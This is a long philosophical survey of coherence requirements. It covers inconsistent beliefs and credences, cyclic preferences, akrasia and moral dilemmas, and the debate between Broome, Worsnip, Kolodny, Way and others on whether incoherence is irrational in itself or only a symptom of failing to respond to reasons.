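# Coherence requirements for agents and responses to inconsistent beliefs and values

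## What inconsistency in beliefs and values is

Beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true together. Philosophers use the broader term "coherence" for how well a person's beliefs, degrees of confidence, preferences and intentions fit together. Most people treat incoherence as a fault, and they often accuse their opponents of it in arguments. Philosophers disagree about what kind of fault it is, whether it is always a fault, and what a person who discovers an inconsistency should do.

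### Beliefs that clash

The simplest case is a pair of contradictory beliefs, as when a woman believes that the pharmacy closes at six and also believes that it doesn't. Often the inconsistency involves more than two beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, so she could check her beliefs in pairs without finding the inconsistency.

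Having inconsistent beliefs is different from failing to draw conclusions from them. Suppose Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he also believes that he himself cannot fly, his beliefs are inconsistent. If he has never considered whether he can fly, his beliefs are consistent, but he has missed something that follows from them. Some philosophers hold that rationality requires people to believe everything their beliefs entail. This is demanding, since every belief has infinitely many trivial consequences and nobody should fill their head with them. Some inconsistencies are also so subtle that only a complex proof would reveal them, so some philosophers call people irrational only if they recognise the inconsistency.

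Credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, can also be inconsistent. By the rules of probability, a person's credences in a statement and in its negation must add up to exactly 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.41 that it won't breaks this rule because the total is 1.01, even though either credence might be sensible alone.

### Preferences and intentions that clash

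A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. They are cyclic if they form a loop, as when she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a shopper choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other balls are equally pretty. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, so whichever box she takes home, she likes another one better.

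The shopper ranks the first red ball above the second, yet ranks each of them level with the third. This happens easily when some differences are too slight to notice. If a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, though anyone can tell the first from the last. So a cycle needn't come from stupidity or whim, since each of the shopper's comparisons makes sense by itself.

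A person's preferences are incomplete when she neither ranks two options nor judges them equally good. She may be unable to say, for example, whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If she thought the two losses exactly equal, sparing one small tomb at Giza should make her prefer losing the pyramids, but it probably wouldn't. More reflection doesn't always close such a gap. Incompleteness is not strictly an inconsistency, but it is included here because much of economics and decision theory assumes that a rational agent can rank everything. It is often harmless, since someone who likes A best of five objects doesn't need to rank the other four.

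Means-end incoherence is intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary to achieve it. For example, a man intends to shop for groceries today and believes that he must get on his bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on his bike. Akrasia, the Greek word for weakness of will, is not intending to do what one believes one ought, all things considered, to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of staying on the couch in front of the television when you judge that it's time to grade the papers.

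Akrasia requires acting against one's judgment of what is best all things considered. A diner who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, is not akratic if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Some philosophers, including Socrates and the twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare, have denied that real akrasia ever happens. Hare held that a person who could do something and doesn't do it can't sincerely think that he ought to. But J. L. Austin's account of dinner at an Oxford college is hard to explain away. Tempted by an ice-cream bombe with one segment per diner, he takes two, conceivably against his principles, and he does so calmly, not because an irresistible urge overcame him.

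### Conflict, ambivalence, hypocrisy and changes of mind

A person's principles can be consistent even when she can't act on all of them. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym at seven, and the two places are far apart. She ought to keep each promise, but she can't keep both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, uses her case to defend the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that this sort of conflict comes from the world rather than from logic. If the gym were right next to the airport, Mary could keep both promises. By contrast, a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting has inconsistent principles, and no change in his circumstances would let him follow both.

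The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus turned this contrast into a test, which McConnell (1988) adopts in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*. A set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Two values that conflict in one situation can easily pass this test. A promise to meet a student may conflict with the duty to help an accident victim, but in some possible worlds no accident ever interferes with an appointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that such conflicts arise because more than one moral precept applies to the same situation.

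Mary's two promises lead to a contradiction only when combined with further principles. One is agglomeration, the principle that if she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. Another is that "ought" implies "can". The first implies that she ought to keep both promises, and the second implies that it's not the case that she ought to, because she can't. Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting agglomeration.

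A set of rules can pass Marcus's test for consistency and still not help someone whose duties conflict. McConnell's example is a defence attorney who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. She could fulfil both duties if clients never lied under oath, but knowing this doesn't help her when one does. McConnell infers that people who object to moral dilemmas want a theory that is not only consistent but also recommends a single course of action.

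Ambivalence means holding favourable and unfavourable attitudes to the same thing at the same time. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, illustrate it with a pecan pie, attractive for its sweetness and unattractive for its calories. These two evaluations are logically consistent, because the pie is both sweet and fattening, although Schneider and Schwarz call ambivalence a consistency violation, as psychologists often do. Ambivalence also differs from uncertainty, since a person can be sure of both evaluations.

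Ambivalence also differs from indifference, but a survey with a single scale from "bad" to "good" cannot distinguish them, because people who are torn and people who are indifferent both choose the middle. Researchers therefore ask for a positive rating P and a negative rating N separately and combine them, for example as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. On scales from 0 to 6, a torn person who gives both ratings a 6 scores 6, a person who feels nothing either way scores 0, and a person who gives one rating a 6 and the other a 0 scores −3.

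Hypocrisy is a mismatch between what people profess and what they think or do. A manager who lectures his staff on punctuality, privately doesn't care about it, and turns up late may still have coherent beliefs and intentions. Observers can't easily distinguish him from an akratic manager, who turns up late despite believing he should be on time, so a gap between someone's words and deeds is weak evidence that their attitudes are incoherent.

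Changing one's mind is not in itself inconsistent either. A traveller who wanted the window seat yesterday and wants the aisle today never held both preferences at once. Some philosophers accept requirements that apply across time, such as a ban on dropping beliefs or intentions arbitrarily. Richard Holton, whose view is the subject of *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, thinks that weakness of will centrally consists in failing to act on one's intentions. But even he counts revising an intention as weakness only when the person should not have revised it. Whether the change is a fault therefore depends on the circumstances.

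### Structural and substantive rationality

Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate, but also that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal will say that he has good reasons for the second belief and none for the first. An anarcho-capitalist, who wants markets and no state, will say the reverse. Both of them, and a third observer with no views on taxation, can see that Ravi has gone wrong without agreeing on which belief is the mistake.

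This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality, isolates one of two senses of "rational". Structural rationality is having attitudes that cohere with one another, whatever the reasons for each of them. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to one's evidence and other reasons, such as by believing what the evidence supports or making sensible decisions (Way 2022, *Fitting Things Together*). A devoted astrologer's beliefs may cohere with one another even though the evidence is against them. Likewise, a gambler who foolishly stakes his life savings on a horse need not be incoherent in any way.

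The two kinds of criticism require different information. To judge whether a student is sensible to aim for medical school, we need to know her chances, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But suppose she intends to go, believes she must take the entrance exam, and doesn't intend to take it. Anyone can see the fault without knowing anything else about her. The fault also hardly depends on the subject matter. Ravi would have the same kind of fault if he believed that all mushrooms are poisonous, knew that chanterelles are mushrooms, and believed that chanterelles are safe.

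Because the verdict is so general, it gives Ravi very little guidance. He learns that he should not hold both beliefs, but to find out which to drop, he has to go back to the reasons for and against taxation, on which the liberal and the anarcho-capitalist disagree.

### Why one contradiction seems to ruin everything

Classical logic, the kind that universities usually teach, supplies a more alarming complaint against Ravi. His beliefs imply that income tax is legitimate and that it is not. From there it is a short way to anything at all:

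1. Start from both halves of the contradiction: income tax is legitimate, and income tax is not legitimate.
2. From the first half, infer that either income tax is legitimate or penguins can fly. An "either-or" statement needs only one true side.
3. The second half rules out the first side. So penguins can fly.

The same argument works for any other statement, including that penguins can't fly. A contradiction therefore entails every statement, a result logicians call explosion. The argument is usually named after the American logician C. I. Lewis, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) William of Soissons had already found it in the twelfth century. Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, points out that explosion follows from the basic rules of deduction and isn't an extra assumption. Anyone who rejects explosion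 must give up a rule that looks innocent, usually the one used in step 3.

If explosion holds, a contradiction entails every statement, so contradictions look intolerable. A theory that contains every statement is useless because it rules nothing out. A single contradiction in Ravi's beliefs about income tax would commit him to every claim about unrelated subjects, such as medicine.

Yet nobody reasons like this. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons orbited the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, implied that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists did not go on to infer whatever they liked from the contradiction. They may have been relying on a logic without explosion, or they may have used classical logic and avoided the inferences that lead to arbitrary conclusions. Explosion concerns what follows from a set of statements,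 not what people actually infer from them. The argument also applies only to beliefs and other statements, so it can't explain what is wrong, if anything, with the shopper's preferences or with staying on the couch.

### Tolerating, resolving and repairing

To tolerate an inconsistency is to keep it and limit its effects. This is necessary for large databases, which commonly contain conflicting entries, because no general procedure is guaranteed to find every contradiction. It is therefore sensible to stop undetected contradictions from producing nonsense in reply to ordinary queries. A person may also have no better option. In 1740, David Hume admitted that he did not know how to correct his earlier opinions or how to make them consistent. He already knew that some of them must be false, so telling him this would not have helped, a point that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent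 Logic* takes from two logicians.

Resolving an inconsistency means ending it by any route. Repairing it means ending it in a way that responds to reasons and keeps as much as possible of what the person thought before. Suppose Ravi objects to all taxes but thinks income tax is acceptable. Because he would like to stop thinking about the problem, he might decide that income tax is really a membership fee. His beliefs would then fit together, but he would be rationalising, since the new belief has only convenience in its favour. To repair the inconsistency, he would have to ask why he objected to taxes in the first place. He might find that his reasons applied only to taxes that nobody had voted for, and narrow his principle accordingly.

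Something similar happens with ambivalence. Schneider and Schwarz report that when a decision matters little to people, they may attend only to the positive side or only to the negative side until they favor that side. Someone with mixed feelings about eating pie can lose them this way, even though the pie has as many calories as before.

Which response Ravi should choose depends on some questions that the definitions leave open. One is whether coherence matters in itself. Way describes a long tradition that gave coherence an especially secure status, and a recent reaction in which it matters only as a byproduct of responding correctly to reasons. Even if coherence has no value of its own, incoherence might lose Ravi money or lead him to abandon plans, which would give him a practical motive to put his attitudes in order. Another question, a factual one, is whether people want to be coherent.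 This includes whether they would call their own circular preferences mistakes, and how far cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that inconsistency is supposed to cause, moves them to change. A third question is whether people and institutions can contain a contradiction once they have one, because tolerating it is a real option only if they can.

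## The view that coherence is a rational requirement in its own right

The philosophers John Broome and Alex Worsnip hold that incoherence is irrational in itself, whether or not the incoherent person has overlooked a reason. Broome reserves the word "rational" for coherence, while Worsnip accepts a second kind of rationality, responsiveness to reasons, and argues that neither kind reduces to the other. In one of Broome's examples, Lois doesn't know that the fish she is about to eat contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she isn't irrational if she does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, whether someone is rational depends only on her mind, while her reasons depend partly on the world outside it.

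### The bootstrapping problem

The main motive for separating coherence from reasons is a problem that Stephen Darwall discussed in 1983. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes this requires using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is means-end incoherent and therefore, it seems, irrational. If all irrationality is a failure to respond to reasons, Jo must have a reason to use a cleaver, and that reason can only come from the plan to kill Jay. Anyone would then be able to acquire strong reasons to do terrible things just by adopting terrible ends.

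Philosophers call this bootstrapping, which means creating a reason for one attitude merely by adopting another, however bad the other is. Beliefs raise the same problem. Broome points out that if believing something gave people a reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would justify itself, because every statement follows from itself.

Darwall's proposed solution was that Jo violates a requirement of coherence, but that this requirement does not affect what Jo has reason to do. On this view, Jo is irrational but still has no reason to pick up the cleaver. Whether this solution works depends on what the requirement is.

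### Narrow and wide scope

Ava, an environmental activist, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. She doesn't intend to do it, so she is akratic. She violates what Broome calls the enkratic requirement, which philosophers have formulated in two ways. Let B stand for "Ava believes that", O for "she ought to", I for "Ava intends to", R for "rationality requires that" and X for any action.

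- Narrow scope: B(OX) → R(IX). If Ava believes that she ought to do X, then rationality requires her to intend to do X.
- Wide scope: R(B(OX) → IX). Rationality requires that, if Ava believes that she ought to do X, she intends to do X.

The two versions differ only in how much of the sentence "rationality requires" applies to. Ava is irrational under both. Under the narrow-scope version, she can comply only by forming the intention to extinguish human life, whereas under the wide-scope version she can also comply by dropping the belief that she ought to do so. The wide-scope requirement prohibits only the combination of believing that you ought to do something and not intending to do it.

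The two versions also allow different inferences. With the narrow-scope version one can argue:

1. If Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life, then rationality requires her to intend to do so.
2. Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life.
3. So rationality requires her to intend to extinguish human life.

Philosophers say that the requirement in line 3 "detaches" from the conditional in line 1. It doesn't detach in the wide-scope version, because there rationality requires only the whole conditional. Reaching line 3 would require a further principle: if P is true, and rationality requires that if P then Q, then rationality requires Q. Most philosophers in this debate reject that principle.

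Bootstrapping returns if one accepts the narrow-scope version and also thinks that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. As Fink explains in *The Property of Rationality*, if someone believes that he ought to drive drunk, rationality requires him to intend to, and so he has a reason to intend to. He can therefore create a reason to drive drunk by coming to believe that he ought to. The wide-scope version gives him only a reason to avoid having the belief without the intention, and he can do that by giving up the belief.

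The narrow-scope version has odd results even if we leave reasons aside. If Ava gives up her belief and never forms the intention, it's hard to see what she has failed to do. And a man who believes both that he ought to go to a party and that he ought not to go would be required both to intend to go and to intend not to go.

The wide-scope version isn't completely safe from bootstrapping, though. Suppose that Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief. Then she can become coherent only by forming the intention to extinguish human life. If she has a reason to be coherent, and a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the only available means to it, she has a reason to form that intention. Broome rejects the principle about means. That seems hard to accept, since someone with a reason to catch a train presumably has a reason to get to the station. Michael Bratman replies that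 the reason to be coherent doesn't apply when a person can't change the attitudes in question. This is less drastic, but it exempts the people who are least able to escape their incoherence.

Broome himself thinks that scope doesn't affect which people are fully rational. Under both versions, Ava meets the requirement if she lacks the belief or has the intention, and fails it otherwise. Fink argues that the two versions can disagree about who is fully rational once some requirements refer to others. An example is a ban on intending something that you know will lead you to have an attitude rationality requires you not to have. Which attitudes rationality rules out can depend on whether the other requirements are narrow or wide.

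### Whether both ways of complying are equally good

That Ava can comply by dropping her belief looks like an advantage in her case but a defect in more ordinary ones. Suppose a man believes that he ought to visit his mother, realises that he isn't going to, and for that reason stops believing that he ought to. He has complied with the wide-scope requirement by rationalising, and Mark Schroeder objects that wide-scope theorists must count this as no worse than following one's conscience.

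Niko Kolodny has a related objection. Reasoning starts from the content of an attitude. The man can reason from "I ought to visit her" to an intention to visit her, but he can't reason from the lack of an intention, because a lack has no content. Kolodny thinks that a requirement can offer two ways of complying only if people can reason their way to each of them, and in cases of akrasia they can reason their way to only one.

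Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, answers both objections by arguing that rationality requires more than coherence. Separate rules, which he calls basing principles, govern what people may base their beliefs and intentions on. We need such rules anyway, because someone who believes what her evidence supports can still be irrational in believing it if she got there by wishful thinking. These principles also explain what is wrong with the man who rationalises. The belief that he ought to visit his mother is a good basis for intending to visit her, but the belief that he won't visit her is no basis for denying that he ought to, since people often fail to do what they ought.

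Schroeder anticipated a reply of this kind and thought it would turn the wide-scope view back into the narrow-scope one. If one rule forbids akrasia and another forbids changing your mind about what you ought to do, you can only comply with both by forming the intention. But Way's rule is weaker. It only forbids dropping the belief because you aren't going to act on it, so Ava may still drop hers because, say, she has found a flaw in the argument that persuaded her.

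Way replies to Kolodny that the test is too demanding. If the man knows that he ought to visit his mother, he may have no rational way to drop that belief, yet the combination of knowing this and not intending to go is still irrational.

I think this defence of the wide-scope view succeeds, but it leaves the coherence requirement with a modest role. The basing principles and the person's evidence now provide most of the guidance on how to get out of an incoherent state. The requirement is still needed to explain why the akratic man has gone wrong, because he may not have based any of his attitudes on bad grounds.

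### Worsnip's account of incoherence

Broome argues for his requirements one at a time and admits that he is "forced to appeal largely to our intuitions". This leaves it unclear why contradictory beliefs, cyclic preferences and akrasia belong on the same list. It also gives us no way to settle disputes about what else should be on it. For example, presumably no requirement forbids hoping that it will rain while having a credence of 0.6 that it will, but Broome's approach doesn't explain why.

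In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip proposes that attitudes are jointly incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one of them under "full transparency". Under full transparency, the person knows and is consciously aware that she has all of the attitudes, and she is neither self-deceived nor fragmented. A person is fragmented if she stores beliefs in separate sets that guide action in different situations.

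Worsnip's first example is about infidelity. You know that your friend's partner is cheating on her, you intend to tell her, and you know that to do so you must phone her today. Yet you don't intend to phone. This is easy to imagine if you keep the awkward call out of your mind. It is much harder to imagine you saying sincerely that you intend to tell her, that this means phoning today, and that you don't intend to phone. We would conclude that you only wish you could tell her. On Worsnip's view, part of the difference between an intention and a wish is that you can keep a wish while aware that you don't intend to do what it requires.

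He treats cyclic preferences in the same way. A philosopher planning his Saturday prefers working on an article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching television, because watching television seems callous by comparison. He prefers television to the article, because he's tired. He can keep all three preferences as long as he compares only two options at a time. He rules out volunteering in favour of the article, then picks television over the article, and never compares television with volunteering. If he had all three options vividly in mind, he would feel pressure to change his preferences.

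People can be incoherent, and often are, when they aren't paying attention. Worsnip denies that he is doing armchair psychology, since his claim is about what counts as a belief or an intention. He also thinks we rely on this claim whenever we interpret other people. If a man who wants a beer heads for the fridge, we infer that he thinks there is beer in it. We are assuming that his attitudes fit together, not that he has good reason to drink, since he might be supposed to be at a child support hearing.

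Philosophers disagree about what makes attitudes incoherent. Some think attitudes are incoherent when they leave a person open to exploitation. Fullhart and Martinez, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, propose that attitudes cohere when it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world at once. This works well for contradictory beliefs, which can't both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such accounts have trouble with credences, and also with akrasia, since it can be true that someone ought to do a thing even if she never does it.

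### Hard cases for the account

Akrasia is also a problem for Worsnip. J. L. Austin's diner, who calmly helps himself to two segments of the ice-cream bombe, seems to know what he thinks and what he intends. Worsnip considers denying that such people really judge that they ought to act otherwise, but decides that this stretches the ordinary notion of a judgment too far. He also considers denying that akrasia is incoherent, but finds this too drastic. He settles on a compromise in which incoherence comes in degrees. The disposition to revise is very strong in means-end incoherence but weaker in akrasia, so other things can block it there.

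The compromise fits how we talk about the two cases. In one of Worsnip's examples, someone admits that she should be giving away most of her income and adds that she won't, which is much easier to understand than the remark about the phone call. But Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, a review of Worsnip's 2021 book, points out that the compromise commits Worsnip to the claim that judging that one ought to do something must, by its nature, involve some disposition to intend it. That seems to conflict with the common view that such judgments are ordinary beliefs, which a person could hold without being motivated to act on them. Kiesewetter thinks Worsnip would, if pressed, accept that akrasia isn't structurally irrational. This would be a large concession, because Broome and many others treat akrasia as a standard example of incoherence.

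The other hard case is the dialetheist, a philosopher who holds that some contradictions are true. After years of reflection, she may say that she believes both a statement and its negation, and feel no urge to revise either belief. Worsnip doubts that she has both beliefs. He doesn't think this makes his theory unusual, because any theory of belief implies that some people misdescribe their own beliefs. He adds that anyone who does find her state of mind intelligible should conclude that she isn't incoherent, and that contradictory beliefs aren't always incoherent.

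So the dialetheist doesn't refute the account, but we can't use it to decide her case either. To apply the test, we must already know whether she can knowingly hold both beliefs, and people disagree about that.

Way's review gives a less exotic example that causes more trouble. Suppose someone believes p, believes that if p then q, has both beliefs in mind, and isn't at all disposed to believe q. This is about as hard to make sense of as the remark about the phone call. By Worsnip's test, then, it is incoherent to believe the premises without believing the conclusion, even for people who have never thought about whether q is true. Worsnip doesn't want this result, because he denies that rationality requires people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs in this way. He denies this partly because of the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book and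 also believes that the book contains a mistake.

In his review of Worsnip's book in *Economics & Philosophy*, Richard Bradley applies its account to the rational requirements that economists and decision theorists list. Completeness would no longer be a requirement, because many people can contemplate a gap in their preferences without being disposed to fill it. Transitivity would only rule out cycles. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A, but she needn't prefer A to C, because she may have no preference between them or may change one of her first two preferences.

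A similar result holds for conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, when people learn that E is true, their new credence in Q should equal their previous credence in Q given E. Worsnip's approach supports a ban on being certain of E while having a credence in Q that differs from one's credence in Q given E. People can satisfy that ban by changing their credence in Q given E, or even by ceasing to be certain of E. Bradley concludes that conditionalization can't be purely a matter of coherence. On Worsnip's approach, then, coherence alone justifies less of standard decision theory than some people thought.

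### Coherence and the mere absence of conflict

Fogal, in *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, complains that Worsnip's book is about incoherence and says little about coherence. He imagines three siblings. Tom believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't fly. His brother Tim also believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, and concludes that he himself can fly. Their sister Tam doesn't care about Superman, but believes that he can fly and that he loves pasta. Tom's beliefs clash, Tim's are ridiculous but support one another, and Tam's are unrelated. If coherence is just the absence of incoherence, Tim and Tam are equally coherent, which seems wrong.

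Fogal and Risberg have since developed the objection in *Coherence and Incoherence*, forthcoming in the *Philosophical Review*. They distinguish two sorts of opposites. A physical object must be either visible or invisible, but it can be neither hot nor cold. They think coherence and incoherence are like hot and cold, and they compare the usual view to Schopenhauer's idea that pleasure is only the removal of pain.

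Worsnip replied in correspondence that there is also a weaker notion of coherence, the mere absence of clashes, and that this is the one he is describing. Fogal and Risberg answer that opposites usually have a common explanation, as tallness and shortness are both a matter of height. They conclude that if an account of incoherence can't be extended to coherence, it is probably wrong about incoherence too. I don't find this last step very convincing, because a doctor can explain what a broken leg is without a theory of athletic fitness.

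Fogal himself holds that attitudes exert pressure for or against one another, in varying strengths. A fourth sibling, Todd, believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but has never considered whether he himself can. According to Fogal, Todd isn't irrational, though his beliefs favour concluding that he can fly. His evidence favours the opposite conclusion. Worsnip objects that on this view coherence and evidence will conflict all the time, and that coherence will often lead people from one mistake to another. Fogal accepts that they will often conflict but sees no problem with this, since morality and self-interest regularly conflict too.

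Pressure towards one particular attitude does look a lot like a softened narrow-scope requirement. It avoids bootstrapping only if the pressure isn't a reason, because otherwise Jo's plan would again supply a reason to use the cleaver. Fogal and Risberg say explicitly that structural rationality implies nothing in particular about reasons. They also agree with Worsnip that Tom is irrational in a way that has nothing to do with his evidence, so they dispute Worsnip's account of coherence but accept that coherence is a standard of its own.

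### Whether incoherence is itself a reason

Kolodny has asked why anyone should care about being coherent. In his book, Worsnip answers that the incoherence of a combination of attitudes gives people a reason to treat it as off-limits when they deliberate. As evidence, he points out that people don't settle related questions one by one. For example, they don't decide whether to believe that Brazil will win this year's World Cup and then consider, as a separate question, whether to believe that France will.

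That example comes from Way's review, and Way explains it more simply by the fact that Brazil and France can't both win. Likewise, a person who would have to fly to reach a conference in Auckland doesn't consider attending without flying, because she can't. Facts about football and geography can explain these cases without appealing to coherence. Way isn't sure that every case can be explained like this.

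Kiesewetter compares coherence to grammar. People usually, but not always, have reasons to speak grammatically, such as wanting others to understand them. It would be strange to insist that there is always a reason to follow a rule of grammar just because it is a rule. He asks what better grounds we have for thinking there is always a reason to be coherent. Worsnip says that it is correct, by the standards of deliberation itself, to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits. Kiesewetter replies that a move can be correct by the standards of a game even when there is no reason to make it, for example when an incorrect move would save someone's life.

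Both reviewers also ask what makes coherence and responsiveness to reasons two kinds of the same thing. Kiesewetter argues that if the two share only a name, Worsnip and Broome don't really disagree, and one of them merely uses the word "rationality" more broadly. I think he's right, but this doesn't show that the position Worsnip and Broome share is false.

Way suggests a variation that would answer the question, in which the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is itself a reason against having that combination. Being rational would then always mean responding to reasons, some of which would be reasons of coherence. This keeps the idea that coherence matters in itself, but it requires reasons of the kind that Kiesewetter doubts. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) argues more cautiously that coherence requirements may have no normative significance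 on their own, but may still matter as part of wider theories of justification and of responding to evidence. Someone who accepts this can still criticise Ava and Jo for their incoherence, but has given up the claim that coherence matters by itself.

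## The view that only reasons matter

Niko Kolodny denies that coherence matters by itself. In "Why Be Rational?", an influential paper from 2005, he accepts that rationality requires people to be coherent but argues that this requirement gives them no reason to be coherent. Other philosophers have since gone further and dropped the separate requirements of coherence. On their view, people only have to respond correctly to their reasons, and incoherence is a sign that they have failed to do so.

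### Kolodny's three arguments

A man has come to believe that he has decisive reason to eat his neighbour's car. The car is bad for the environment, and his vegan diet has left him short of iron. Brown (2024), in *Is Rationality Normative for Reasoning?*, uses a case like this to explain Kolodny's first argument, which is about bootstrapping:

1. Suppose that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires.
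2. At least some requirements have narrow scope. In particular, if someone believes that he has decisive reason to do something, rationality requires him to intend to do it.
3. Then the man has a reason to intend to eat the car, simply because he believes that he has one.
4. But he has no such reason.
5. So people don't always have a reason to do what rationality requires.

Premise 2 is the weak point. Kolodny supports it with his test about reasoning one's way to compliance, but Way rejects that test. Joseph Raz's version of the argument works even if every requirement has wide scope. It relies on the principle that a reason to achieve something is also a reason to do anything that would help achieve it. Intending to eat the car would make the man coherent, so if he has a reason to be coherent, he has some reason to intend to eat the car, even though dropping his belief would work just as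 well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers, including Broome, reject Raz's principle, at least as a general rule.

In his second argument, Kolodny challenges others to say what reason there could be to be coherent. Coherence often helps people achieve their goals and avoid some false beliefs. But as Brown points out, it doesn't always help. If someone's goal is harmful, it may be better if they don't take the means to it, and someone who starts from a false premise can reason coherently to more falsehoods.

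Philosophers have therefore looked for a benefit that coherence always brings. For Christine Korsgaard, the benefit is being an agent at all; for Michael Bratman, it is governing oneself; and for Carl Mildenberger, it is being interpretable by others. Such a proposal works only if coherence always brings the benefit and everyone always has a reason to pursue it. Mildenberger's proposal looks doubtful on both counts. We can easily make sense of a woman with two conflicting beliefs about when the pharmacy closes, and a spy may have every reason not to be interpretable.

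The remaining option is that people have a reason to be coherent that doesn't rest on any further reason. Its defenders cite the philosopher H. A. Prichard, who argued in 1912 that it is a mistake to ask for a general reason to be moral. Kolodny replies that it seems fetishistic to pursue coherence for its own sake. This second argument can't prove that there is no reason to be coherent, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think there is one.

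The third argument assumes that people should be able to take a reason for an attitude into account when deciding whether to have that attitude. Brown imagines someone who believes the economy will shrink next quarter because she finds that all the evidence suggests it will. She doesn't count the belief's fit with her other beliefs as a further reason for it. Doing so would be superfluous, because she has nothing left to settle once she knows what the evidence suggests. Fit would also be the wrong kind of reason, since it concerns her psychology and not the economy. She may not even be able to form a belief on that basis.

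### Why coherence still seems binding

If Kolodny is right, he has to explain why people feel they must do something when they notice that they are incoherent. He argues that the pressure comes from what they already believe about their reasons. Suppose Darren believes that his evidence supports the claim that the earth is flat, but doesn't yet believe that it is flat. According to Kolodny, when we say that rationality requires Darren to believe that the earth is flat, we mean only that Darren thinks he has conclusive reason to believe it. The requirement therefore looks like a reason to Darren. He feels pressure to change his mind when someone calls him irrational, because this reminds him of a reason he thinks he has. But he is wrong about his evidence, and he has no reason to believe that the earth is flat.

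This works well for Darren and for akrasia. It doesn't explain why the rest of us, who don't share Darren's view of the evidence, also think he is open to criticism. And many incoherent people have no relevant beliefs about reasons. The self-proclaimed great cook who overcooked the eggs may never have asked what she has reason to believe.

### Incoherence as a symptom

Kolodny later explained some of these cases differently. Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), made that explanation part of a general theory of rationality. They propose that whenever someone's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them must lack sufficient support from the person's reasons.

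If two clocks in a room show different times, anyone can tell that at least one is wrong, even without knowing what time it is. But the mismatch isn't a further fault, and once each clock shows the right time there is nothing left to fix. Ravi's beliefs about taxation are similar. His evidence can't sufficiently support both, so a neutral observer can tell that he has made a mistake somewhere, which is to hold whichever belief lacks support.

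Applying this view to akrasia takes one more step. The man in the earlier example believes that he ought to visit his mother but doesn't intend to. If his evidence doesn't support that belief, he shouldn't hold it. If his evidence does support it, he should intend to go. So either his belief or his lack of intention is a mistake.

The relevant reasons are the ones that a person's evidence makes available. In *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of Kiesewetter's book, Worsnip (2018) illustrates this with a glass that seems to contain gin and tonic but contains petrol. Someone who can't detect the petrol isn't irrational to drink it. But if her evidence strongly suggested petrol and she obstinately kept believing it was gin, drinking it would be irrational, even if her attitudes fitted together perfectly. This also answers Broome's example of Lois and the fish. The salmonella doesn't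 count against Lois's rationality, because she has no evidence of it.

If the theory works, it removes Kolodny's problems. Nobody needs a further reason to do what they have reason to do. There is also no bootstrapping. Jo goes wrong by adopting a plan to kill Jay, but the plan doesn't give Jo a reason to pick up the cleaver.

### An optional shopping trip

A man could go to the supermarket today, but he could just as well not go. His evidence shows that he can only get there by bike. It isn't wrong for him to intend to go, or to believe that he must get on his bike to do so. It also isn't wrong for him to lack the intention to get on his bike, since he doesn't have to go. Yet if he combines all three, he is means-end incoherent.

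Kolodny and Lord suggest that adopting an intention can change a person's reasons. Before the man decided to go, he was free not to get on his bike. Now that he intends to go, he has to intend to get on it, so he has made a mistake after all. This sounds like bootstrapping, but it needn't be as bad as in Jo's case. When an end is bad, the intention to pursue it is already at fault, so the theory only has to say that intentions create reasons when their ends are acceptable. It is harder to accept that the new reason must be decisive, since the man can get rid of it at any moment by deciding to stay at home, and nothing counts against his doing that.

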